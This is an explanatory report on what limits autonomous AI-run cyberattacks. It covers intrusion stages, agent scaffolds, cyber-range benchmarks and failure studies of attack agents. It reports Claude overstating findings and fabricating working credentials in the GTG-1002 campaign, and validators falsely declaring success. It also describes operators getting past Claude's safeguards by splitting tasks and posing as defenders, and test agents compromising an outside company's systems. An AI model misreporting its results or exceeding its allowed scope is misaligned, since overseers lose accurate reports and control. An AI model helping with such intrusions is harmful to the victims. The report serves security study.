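# How Far Operational Competence Limits Autonomous Cyberattacks, and How Better Models Change It

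## Stages of an intrusion and the parts of an attacking agent

An autonomous cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems in which an AI agent carries out most of the steps that a human hacker would otherwise perform. The agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through software tools and reads the result. Much of the early testing of such agents covered single tasks, such as finding the flaw in a program or writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. But an intrusion can take dozens of steps on different machines, and most of those steps depend on an earlier one having worked. Operational competence is the ability to plan and carry out the whole sequence, judge results, recover from errors and avoid being stopped.

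OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities distinguish developing exploits from carrying out a whole attack. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and execute a new kind of attack from end to end against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra in this category. The evidence it gave was about flaws and exploits, including an exploit chain that broke out of a hardened browser, and it described no complete intrusion into a defended network.

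### One company from start to finish

Take a fictional haulage company, Marlow Freight, with 300 employees, one office network and a server that holds its customer contracts.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out which remote-login service Marlow uses, who works in accounts, and whether any of its public-facing software is out of date. Next, the attacker gains first access, perhaps through a flaw that Marlow has not patched or a password that a dispatcher typed into a fake login page. The attacker now has a foothold on the dispatcher's PC, but with the dispatcher's rights can only book lorries and print labels.

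The attacker's next step depends on what is on the PC. An IT technician who logged in last week to fix the printer left traces of the login there, and taking them is credential theft. The technician's account opens other machines in the office, and moving from one to the next is lateral movement. On one of them the attacker takes over an administrator's account, gaining higher privileges that are enough to control the domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to what. The attacker can finally reach the contracts, and can copy them out or encrypt every machine and demand a ransom.

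MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps the standard catalogue of these stages, called ATT&CK. It lists 15 "tactics", each defined by the attacker's reason for an action, and the October version kept that number (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Marlow's story uses about half of them. The stages follow a looser order than the story suggests, because an intruder has to look around again after every move, and two of the tactics (hiding one's actions and breaking the defender's security tools) can matter at any point.

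Suppose the technician changed passwords on Monday. The exploit worked and the intruder still has a foothold, but every later stage depends on a login that no longer works. A competent intruder notices this and looks for another way in, a skill that finding the original flaw did not require.

Criminals and spies have so far used models mostly to help prepare attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 had used the model to develop attack capabilities, mainly malware, and 54 had used it for lateral movement. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so the proportions may not hold for attackers in general. The campaign with the highest risk score, a state-sponsored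 espionage operation labelled GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because its operators had built software to chain the techniques into an operation.

### The loop, the scaffold and the budget

That software is called a scaffold. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes scaffolds as external structures around a model that let it use tools or break a task into parts. A model on its own produces text. The scaffold turns some of that text into commands, runs them and returns the output to the model.

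*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent with three parts. The "orchestrator", a language model, receives a goal and writes a plan. The "executor" runs the proposed commands on the target machines and returns the output, including error messages. The "validator" compares this output with a criterion for success and decides whether the agent should continue, retry, submit its result or stop. If the agent continues or retries, the loop starts again. At Marlow, for example, the goal might be to reach the file server, and the plan might be to use the technician's login. The agent tries to connect and is refused. It should then conclude that the login no longer works and search for a different one.

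This system used the same language model as both orchestrator and validator, so a misreading the model is prone to can occur in both roles.

A third element, memory, carries results from one turn to the next. Lohrasbi and colleagues' agent stored its past plans, actions, outputs and verdicts, and after each task the model added what it had learned to a knowledge base. The agent recorded any result that the validator accepted, even if it was false. If the agent finds the technician's username in a log and records it as a working login, every later plan starts from a login that does not exist. The researchers evidently saw the same risk in their own analysis, because they told the models that graded the logs not to infer credentials from a known username.

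All of this uses tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A token budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt, and it can differ widely between tests. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* used 45,000 tokens as the reference for a single model call. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) drew on runs of up to 100 million tokens for a whole attack. No current scaffold can show the model the full record of a run that long, so these runs relied on "context compaction", in which the scaffold periodically condenses the older part of the record and the model works from the shorter version. Any detail left out of the condensed version is lost unless the agent finds it again.

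Agents also run out of context or give up well before they have tried every promising approach. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark for work on software flaws, recorded agents that filled their context window (the text a model can take in at once) with long outputs and large files, and others that quit after a few failed hypotheses. Testers impose limits too. *RangeFactory* (2026) allowed 300 turns and one hour per run, and counted refusals, early stopping and exhausted budgets as failures. A failed run under such rules might mean that the agent was unable to do the task, refused to do it, or needed more time.

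### What operational competence consists of

It helps to split the competence into four abilities, because an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

The most basic part of an attacking agent is the one that judges results. The agent has to know whether its last action worked, which machines and accounts it now controls, and which of its beliefs are still guesses. A command can run without error and still not give the attacker what the next stage requires.

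An attacking agent also needs to plan and to recover from failures. Lohrasbi and colleagues distinguish a bad strategy (steps in the wrong order, missing reconnaissance) from a good strategy badly executed (the wrong machine, the wrong account, a mistyped command), and both from a failure to adapt when the evidence already supports a change of course. By their test, an agent that keeps its failed assumption and changes only the syntax, the tool or the hostname is repeating itself, not adapting. At Marlow, trying the dead password through five different programs would count as repetition.

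Sustaining a long chain of steps is a separate ability, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the attack with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% per step, the probability is 72%. If the 95% agent can retry each failed step once and notices every failure, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and it completes the attack 92% of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, the rate per step is about 97.4% and it completes the attack 43% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a real network often offers more than one route. But they show that an agent can gain more from noticing its mistakes than from making somewhat fewer of them.

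According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described such lapses in agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's state and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. The report predates the strongest models of 2026, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it still does.

The last ability is coping with defenders. At a company with a security team, every action may trigger an alert, and the team may close the account or disconnect the machine that the agent depends on. This makes retrying risky. The five failed logins that used up a few thousand of a test agent's tokens could make a real intruder lose its foothold.

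### Degrees of autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for very different arrangements. At one end, a human attacker asks a chatbot for a script or a phishing email and does the rest by hand. In the middle, an operator, who sets the targets and goals, directs one or more agents that work on the network and steps in to approve or correct their actions. At the other end, an agent runs with no operator. Someone may have released it on purpose, or it may have strayed from its assigned task, as when agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests compromised another company's systems.

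Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* similarly divides human-directed attacks into AI-generated, AI-augmented and AI-orchestrated. The security firm adds that an operator may gain first access manually and leave everything after it to an agent, a handover that a single label for the whole attack hides.

Autonomy is also different from skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent to only observing it, and treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. An operator can let a weak agent run entirely unsupervised, though it will fail, or insist on approving every move a strong agent makes.

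Human help with an agent's plan is easy to overlook. Lohrasbi and colleagues ran their agents in three modes. In the first, a penetration-testing expert solved the scenario by hand beforehand and gave the agent an ordered list of subtasks with a success criterion for each. In the second, the model divided the goal into subtasks itself. In the third, it had only the objective and whatever it could observe from its foothold. If the model issues every command, it is "100% autonomous" by one measure in all three modes, even though a human did much of the planning in the first.

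The best-known figure of this kind comes from GTG-1002. Anthropic estimated that its model carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" on its own, while humans supervised and made the strategic decisions. It based the estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as describing thousands of requests, often several per second. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* put only the upper figure in its headline and left out the word "tactical", though its text gave the full wording. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation had been.

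Both sides could be right, because they may be counting different things. Here are some invented numbers for an attack on Marlow Freight:

| Unit of counting | Total | Agent's part | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 4,000 | 3,960 | 99% |
| Hours of work | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Decisions to enter a new machine or take data | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Choice of victim | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Counting activity can also inflate an incompetent agent's share of an attack. An agent that tries the technician's password 500 times after it has stopped working adds 500 commands to its total. To be informative, a percentage needs a stated unit and some account of what would have happened without human involvement.

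### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Researchers mostly measure attacking agents with two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent connects to a vulnerable system and has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Grading is easy because a program only has to check whether the text matches. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which the agent must complete a series of steps to reach a goal, so testers can score how far it got. For example, AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

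Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute had moved towards ranges. Capture-the-flag tasks typically run on a handful of Linux containers in a flat network, where every machine can reach every other and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. They contain few red herrings and hardly any monitoring. Much of the work in a real intrusion is tedious exploration that nobody would put into a puzzle for human players, and Ghanem suspected that the important bottlenecks lay there. An agent in a range has to backtrack and use what it finds in one part of the network in another.

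So a high score on isolated tasks does not guarantee a high score on multi-stage attacks. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on both. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on isolated network-attack tasks and 27% on multi-stage scenarios that require planning and recovery, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and 59%. The models scored almost the same on the isolated tasks, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often on the scenarios. Chaining may not account for the whole gap between the two kinds of problem, since the individual steps in the scenarios could also be harder, and both sets of problems are small. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the isolated tasks was already too high for them to show much of GPT-6 Astra's clear improvement.

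Ranges also leave out parts of a real intrusion. Ghanem said that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker had already gained initial access, which removes an entire stage. Results also depend on how much information the instructions contain. *RangeFactory* found that a map of the network helped its four agents only modestly, whereas a list of the target services, their known flaws and the required credentials helped all of them substantially. AISI later saw a model complete both of its ranges, but *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already cautioned that these networks contained no active defenders and that agents were not penalized for setting off alarms.

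## False reports of success in the first AI-run campaigns

In November 2025 Anthropic described what it believes is the first documented large-scale cyberattack that an AI agent carried out mostly on its own. The company had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September and traced it to GTG-1002, which it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts and warned victims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and "a handful" of successful intrusions.

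### How the campaign ran

The operators' scaffold split an attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a login, and gave each one to a separate copy of Claude. Each task looked harmless on its own. The operators also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive testing, which kept Claude cooperating until the persistence of the activity triggered Anthropic's detection.

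Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, a human entered a target. In the second, Claude did reconnaissance on several targets at once, and in one of the successful intrusions it mapped the whole internal network and identified the valuable databases. In the third, it looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploit code, and summarized its findings for a human, who decided whether to go ahead. In the fourth, once inside, it collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems to see what each one opened. Humans reviewed the results and approved access to the most sensitive systems. In the fifth, Claude searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value, and a human approved what to take. The sixth phase, documentation, ran throughout the campaign. Claude kept files on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress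 of the attack. The operators could use these files to resume after a break, and Anthropic has evidence that they later handed their access to other teams.

Anthropic gives working times for two of these sequences. Finding a flaw and getting in through it took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of the human's. Emptying and sorting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of the human's. The human therefore supplied between 1% and 14% of the working time. Anthropic's shorter public summary put the number of important human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told the Wall Street Journal that some were a plain "Yes, continue" and another was "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" (reprinted in Technology Magazine, 2026).

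### What Claude reported wrongly

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as critical discoveries. In *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test*, Tangermann quotes Klein as saying that Claude might report getting into an internal system when it had not. Anthropic gives no counts, so nobody outside the company can tell how often Claude's reports were false.

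Claude was supposed to test the stolen logins, so logins that did not work should have been the easiest of these errors to catch. It still reported some of them as working, so it must have skipped some tests, misread the results or recorded them wrongly. Anthropic does not say which. The operator who had to approve the use of stolen credentials therefore could not trust Claude's list.

Public information reported as secret needs a different kind of check. Suppose an agent successfully copies a genuine price list from Marlow Freight's file server. The list was worth stealing only if Marlow doesn't publish the same prices on its website, and someone has to know or look up whether it does. A spy agency mainly wants information that isn't public, so this judgement is central to its work, and the person who approved the final haul had to make it.

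Exaggerated claims of access misled the operator earlier, when he or she read Claude's write-up and decided which target to pursue. If the write-up called an ordinary login page an internal system, the operator would put effort into the wrong company. Exaggerations are also harder to spot than inventions, because they are partly true.

Anthropic writes that the operators had to validate every claimed result. Even occasional fabrication could make this necessary, because real successes are rare, so a few false reports can make up a large share of the claimed successes. Suppose an agent tries 100 stolen logins, of which 5 work. If it recognizes all 5 and wrongly reports success on 5% of the other 95, it reports about ten working logins. About half of those are false, even though the agent judged 95% of the cases correctly.

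Anthropic called the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because full autonomy would remove the person who was catching them. A scaffold can do some of the checking. GTG-1002's scaffold already checked exploits by waiting for the attacked system to send a signal back to the attackers, which is evidence that does not depend on Claude's interpretation. That check covers neither of the errors Anthropic names. Better engineering could probably solve one of them, the login that did not work, but the other needs judgement.

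### How a false report spreads

An operator who catches a false report at once loses only a few minutes, but if nobody catches it, it goes into the records and later steps build on it. GTG-1002's scaffold kept the state of each attack, merged results from many sessions and based new requests on earlier findings. A false entry could therefore have affected later steps, though Anthropic does not trace any particular one through the campaign.

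Suppose an agent inside Marlow's network records that an administrator's login works when it doesn't. A second agent receives this entry without the output it was based on, tries to use the login to reach the domain controller, and is refused. Because the password is recorded as good, the second agent concludes that a firewall blocked it, and records that too. A third agent then avoids a route that was actually open. A reviewer who checks only the claimed successes will miss the false firewall entry because it looks like an ordinary failure.

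GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards by giving each copy of Claude a narrow task without the wider context, so that it would not recognize an attack. This may have made false reports of success more likely, because a copy without that context also cannot tell when a new finding contradicts the others. Adding an automatic validator does not necessarily help, because validators in laboratory tests have also overstated success.

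### The dispute over GTG-1002's autonomy

Security researchers criticized Anthropic's account of the campaign within days. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who objected that the techniques were all off the shelf. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file traces that defenders use to recognize a known intruder. Daniel Card, quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called the whole thing a marketing stunt.

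The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work is the most doubtful claim, since Anthropic inferred it from the pace and pattern of activity. The company's full report applies the figure to "tactical work", but its summary applies it to "the campaign", which covers much more. The summary also originally gave the pace as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to "often multiple per second". Thirty agents that each sent a request every ten seconds would reach three per second. Such a pace strongly suggests that no human was typing the requests, but it is poor evidence of how much they achieved. The human share also appears to exclude the work of building the scaffold, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system and "human intensive".

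Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, and it would be the same if most of that work had failed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, seems to have read it as a success rate. He told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reprinted remarks in which he asked why models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time, but as far as anyone knows, they didn't. The invented logins suggest that the attackers had much the same trouble with hallucinations as everybody else, and dealt with it by having a person check the results.

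The low success rate, a handful out of 30, is harder to interpret. Nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same organizations, and Anthropic cut the campaign short. Anthropic also does not say where the other two dozen or so attempts failed, so the published evidence does not show whether Claude needed a better exploit to get in or got in and then lacked the operational competence to continue.

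Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements, which partly answers Beaumont. Jen Easterly, former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, complained that outsiders did not know where the model had hallucinated, how often humans had to intervene or how reliable the outputs were. Her complaint is harder to answer. The estimate of four to six decisions partly addresses how often humans intervened, but Anthropic has published little about where the model hallucinated or how reliable its outputs were.

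Klein's description, which seems well supported, was more modest than the headlines. He told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people, "but you still need a human operator".

### A cloud intrusion that survived its errors

Errors of this kind do not always stop an attack. On 28 November 2025 an intruder entered a company's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, using a login that the company had left in publicly readable storage. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed the intrusion from the account's logs for the security firm Sysdig. The intruder had keys to an administrator's account within eight minutes. Over an hour and 51 minutes, the intruder used 19 identities, collected secrets and internal data, ran AI models at the victim's expense and briefly rented a machine that costs about $33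 an hour.

The logs show that the intruder made many mistakes. The intruder guessed the names of administrator roles, and some guesses were wrong. The first user account the intruder tried to take over had "admin" in its name but no administrator rights. Later, the intruder tried to enter other accounts in the victim's organization, but three of the account numbers did not belong to the organization. Two of these were runs of ascending and descending digits. A set-up script for the rented machine pointed to a code repository under Anthropic's name that does not exist.

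These inventions did little harm to the attack because little depended on them. AWS either accepts or refuses a request to enter an account, so an invented account number produced an error immediately and the intruder moved on. Gaining administrator rights was also easy, because the stolen login had permission to rewrite a small program that ran with those rights. How much an invention harms an attack seems to depend on how soon something outside the model contradicts it and how much the agent has built on it by then. The invented repository could have done more harm. The script continues if the download fails, but its final step runs a training program from the folder that the download should have filled. The intruder shut the machine down after five minutes, and Brucato and Clark do not know why.

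The case is weaker evidence about AI than GTG-1002, where Anthropic could see what the model did. Brucato and Clark had only the victim's logs, so they inferred the use of a language model from the speed, the carefully commented code, a session named "claude-session" and the invented details. A careless human could have left at least one of the invented details, since technical manuals use the ascending digits as a sample account number. Because the inventions are part of the evidence that an AI was involved, nobody can use the case to estimate how often an AI invents things.

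### Whether the errors persisted in 2026

Both intrusions used models from 2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Brucato and Clark predicted that hallucinations would become rarer as attacking agents grew more accurate. The 2026 incident reports do not show whether this prediction was right, since most describe what the attackers achieved and contain little about their agents' mistakes.

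One exception is JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that Sysdig described in July 2026. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the error and sent a working correction 31 seconds later, according to The Decoder. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the original tables and left a ransom note, but it never saved the decryption key. The payment address in the note was a sample from Bitcoin's developer documentation, according to Forkast. Sysdig thinks the agent probably reproduced it from its training data, though the operator may have put it there as a placeholder. The attack looked complete, but the attackers could neither collect the ransom nor restore the data. A human was directing the agent, as Scholes (2026) points out in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, but apparently not a skilled one. If the agent did produce the address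 itself, this is the same kind of error as in 2025, but with no competent reviewer to catch it.

Other attackers have built more checking into their scaffolds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Russian-speaking criminal's scaffold re-tested each finding for working access before reporting it. A Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence for any flaw they claimed to find, and a French-speaking hacktivist had agents vet the findings of different AI models. Humans also kept reviewing the results. These precautions suggest that attackers still did not trust agents' claims, although thieves were testing stolen passwords long before AI. Anthropic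 gives no rate of false claims for these operations. It also found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, so the report does not show how the strongest models behave.

Attackers evidently do not always need an expert to review the AI's work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave only vague instructions and left it to Claude to confirm that it had gained access. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported on a criminal who used a team of agents. False reports of success have plainly not deterred attackers from using AI. According to the tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), AI did some of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 attacks reported for 2025 and in 79 of the 177 reported for 2026 up to 17 November.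 The tracker counts only attacks that someone noticed and reported, so part of the rise may be due to closer attention.

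## Planning errors and failed recovery within an attack

When an agent builds on a false success report, later steps eventually fail. The agent can still save the attack if it then questions whether the login it recorded ever worked. Otherwise, it will look for the fault elsewhere. Lohrasbi and colleagues, whose three-part agent served as an example earlier, examined complete attack logs as well as final scores to find out what stops such agents from making progress.

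The test network imitated a company's, with several subnets, domain controllers and deliberate misconfigurations. In the first scenario, the agent starts with an ordinary account on a workstation where an administrator is still logged in. It has to take over the administrator's identity, read a protected file on another machine and clean up after itself. An expert divided this work into nine subtasks. The second scenario has ten subtasks and starts on a jump server, a machine that staff use as a gateway to others, then leads through a workstation to the domain controller. Nobody defended the network, and detection never stopped an agent, so the agents failed under easier conditions than they would face at a monitored company.

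The study covered six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The main comparison leaves out the last two. The agents worked in three modes: with the expert's list of subtasks (expert-defined), with a list of their own (self-scaffolded) or with only the objective (fully autonomous). For each combination of model, scenario and mode, the researchers picked the run that got furthest and had five newer models judge its whole log. This produced 29 complete panels, or 145 judgments. A thirtieth panel is incomplete because a provider's cybersecurity filter blocked one of the judges.

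### Five kinds of failure

Each judge named one main cause for the trouble in a run. Here are the five categories that concern the agent and its scaffold, with invented examples from Marlow Freight:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Steps are missing, in the wrong order or based on an unchecked assumption | The agent plans to enter the file server as the technician without checking whether technicians have access |
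| Action execution | The plan is sound but the agent carries it out wrongly | The agent has the right password and sends it to the wrong machine |
| State interpretation | The agent is wrong about what it has or controls | A program starts on a PC and crashes, and the agent records that it controls the PC |
| Recovery | The evidence shows that an approach has failed, and the agent keeps to it | The server refuses the password, and the agent tries it again through other programs |
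| Validation | The validator or another part of the scaffold misjudges a result or blocks progress | The validator accepts a new file as proof that the agent copied the contracts, but the file is empty |

The judges could also choose a fault in the network itself or "other".

One invalid password could fall under several of these headings, so the judges had to separate the visible symptom (the login fails) from the immediate cause (the password is wrong) and the root cause (the agent never checked the password). They counted a single failed command as a bottleneck only if its cause persisted or it blocked a later step.

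### When a retry counts as recovery

Agents usually keep acting after an error, so Lohrasbi and colleagues counted a response as adaptation only if the agent revised its hypothesis, obtained something it was missing, gathered evidence to distinguish between explanations, or took a substantially different route. A reworded command that rested on the same failed assumption did not count.

Suppose Marlow's file server refuses the technician's password. Either the password is no longer valid or technicians aren't allowed to log in to that server. Trying the password again on the file server wouldn't show which, but the agent can find out by trying it once on the PC where the technician logged in last week.

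*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) describes an actual run of the system it studies, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens on one search for credentials that kept ending in timeouts or failed downloads. The validator correctly marked the subtask as unmet, but the agent carried on as if it had privileged access and reused an earlier administrator password on a machine where it was not valid. The run did not reach its goal. GTG-1002's operators had to deal with logins that Claude wrongly reported as working, whereas here the agent ignored a failure that the validator had reported. Better checking would not have helped unless the scaffold also stopped the agent from continuing without the credentials.

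Claude Opus 4.5 did better in the first scenario with a plan of its own. After failing to extract the administrator's credentials, it switched to guessing passwords and reached the objective. Mamun and colleagues report that, in what appears to be the same run, it completed 19 of its 20 planned subtasks, missing only the one to obtain those credentials.

### A score for expensive steps

An agent can also get through a step at great cost. To find such steps, Lohrasbi and colleagues calculated a bottleneck score, B, from the tokens, attempts and time that an agent spent on a subtask:

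B = max(0, z(tokens)) + max(0, z(attempts)) + max(0, z(time))

Each z is a standardised value. It gives the distance between the agent's figure and the average of all agents on the same subtask, measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely the figures spread). Here is an example with invented numbers, for an agent trying to obtain a working administrator login:

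| Measure | Average of all agents | Standard deviation | This agent | z | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attempts | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Minutes | 10 | 4 | 8 | −0.5 | 0 |

The agent's score is 1.5 + 2.0 + 0 = 3.5. The agent was slightly faster than average, but the formula replaces negative values with zero, so speed does not offset wasted attempts.

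The score is relative, so if every agent had used 70,000 tokens on this subtask, those tokens would have added nothing to any agent's score. The score also changes when another model joins the comparison, and it does not depend on whether the agent succeeded. The researchers used it only in expert-defined mode, because agents that write their own lists do not share subtasks. High scores clustered in credential and lateral-movement tasks. This fits an example from Mamun and colleagues, in which a fully autonomous agent tried 15 times to obtain one administrator's credentials, used about 260,000 tokens and never succeeded.

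### What held the agents back

The next table shows the main diagnoses for the four models in the main comparison. Each run has five judgments, so "5 of 20" means 5 of the 20 judgments from four runs.

| Scenario and mode | Most common main cause | Judgments that found no real adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| First, expert-defined | Action execution | 5 of 20 |
| First, self-scaffolded | Planning | 15 of 20 |
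| First, fully autonomous | Planning | 20 of 20 |
| Second, expert-defined | Planning | 20 of 20 |
| Second, self-scaffolded | Action execution | 20 of 20 |
| Second, fully autonomous | Planning | 12 of 15 |

In the first scenario, as one would expect, agents given an expert's plan struggled mostly with wording commands and using tools, while agents that had to plan for themselves struggled with planning. In the second scenario, however, agents still made planning errors when they had an expert's list of steps, because an agent cannot tell from a step such as "reuse the password" whether the password it holds is the right one. When they made their own plans, they mostly failed at executing actions, for example by launching the wrong program or leaving placeholders in commands.

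In expert-defined mode, no agent reached the last three of the second scenario's ten subtasks. Mamun and colleagues list these as reading the protected file, removing a planted script and deleting the remaining tools. The seventh was to get a program running with the domain administrator's rights, so the agents stopped just before the attack would have achieved its purpose.

Planning errors were the main cause, alone or tied with another, in 15 of the 23 runs in the comparison. Of all 145 judgments, 88 mentioned an unsupported assumption. A recurring one was that credentials for an account in one domain would also work for an account in another, a mistake that changing tools does not fix.

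The adaptation figures may be biased, because the judges read each log to the end and knew how the run had turned out. In the first scenario, the counts are exactly what they would be if every judge had credited the runs that reached the goal and faulted all the others. Adaptation may have made those runs succeed, or judges may be quicker to call a run rigid when they know it failed.

Planning seems to become a bigger obstacle as attacks get longer. For *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers classified 200 failed runs of five older agents. They attributed 42% to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning or losing track of the attack's state. On web tasks of one to three steps, better tools fixed 68% of the failures. On a five-machine network where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted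 whatever tools the agent had.

### Validators that err towards success

Lohrasbi and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the validator's explanations from 0 to 1, using 19 runs for declared successes and 18 for declared failures. Explanations of failures scored higher than explanations of successes for both caution (0.92 against 0.70) and grounding in the evidence (0.90 against 0.81).

Wrongly accepting a failure is more harmful than wrongly rejecting a success, because it can mislead the agent's later plans rather than just prompt another attempt. In each setting, the validator or another part of the scaffold was judged to have contributed to the problem in at least 72% of the judgments. In some cases, the validator had treated a program starting as proof that it worked.

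But the caution scores apply to explanations, and a validator can explain a correct verdict carelessly. Mamun and colleagues give somewhat conflicting accounts of whether the verdicts were correct. They checked every verdict in their expert-defined runs by hand and found that it matched the success criteria, but they also call verification a consistent weak point, prone to errors in both directions.

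Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence on false claims in *From Assistant to Agent*. They ran three hacking systems on 20 tasks, each involving a machine with a publicly known flaw, and read all 360 logs by hand. The systems claimed 132 successes, of which at most 69 were valid. Some of the rejected claims would still count as successes for an attacker, because the researchers also rejected results that an agent reached through a flaw other than the assigned one. But many claims rested on weak evidence. In one run, a server returned an error message and the agent continued as though it could now run commands there.

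### How far to trust the diagnoses

Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the best run of each combination. The failures are more telling because they occurred in even the strongest attempts, but this selection makes it impossible to estimate how often they occur.

The judges' reliability is a bigger worry. The researchers had no human labels to compare them with, and in 11 of the 23 runs fewer than four of the five judges agreed on the main cause. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested model judges on runs of a text game with one deliberately planted error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in only 56 to 59% of the runs. The hacking study used other models and a different task, choosing a category for each log, but its five judges could still agree on a wrong diagnosis.

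However, human readers have found much the same repetition. Yu and colleagues recorded it in two thirds of their 291 failed runs. One agent was explicitly warned not to repeat a failed edit and later tried it again. The problem also occurs outside hacking. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) also used a model to annotate failed runs, in this case 95 runs of agents doing other work, such as answering research questions. In 72% of these runs, evidence against the crucial error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

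Agents do correct many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 1,403 errors in web and office tasks and found that agents corrected 725 of them without help. The correction rate ranged from about a third to about two thirds, depending on the model. One of these errors was typing an airport code into the browser's address bar, which the agent could see on its screen. The hacking agents could also often repair a badly written command after a few tries, but they seem much better at correcting an action than at giving up a mistaken belief.

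### Two agents on a 46-machine network

The Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre ran into related problems when it tried out agents for a national defence exercise. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing tools could devise attacks for the exercise, whose office network had 46 machines in four compartments. They ran Cochise, an agent built for attacking company networks, and OpenHands, a general programming agent, three times each. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each run lasted between 2 and 5.5 hours.

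Both agents found machines, services and possible flaws, but neither reached lateral movement. Cochise never gained initial access. It dismissed exploits without trying them because a version number did not match, and it kept working on minor information leaks on the web server instead of examining other machines.

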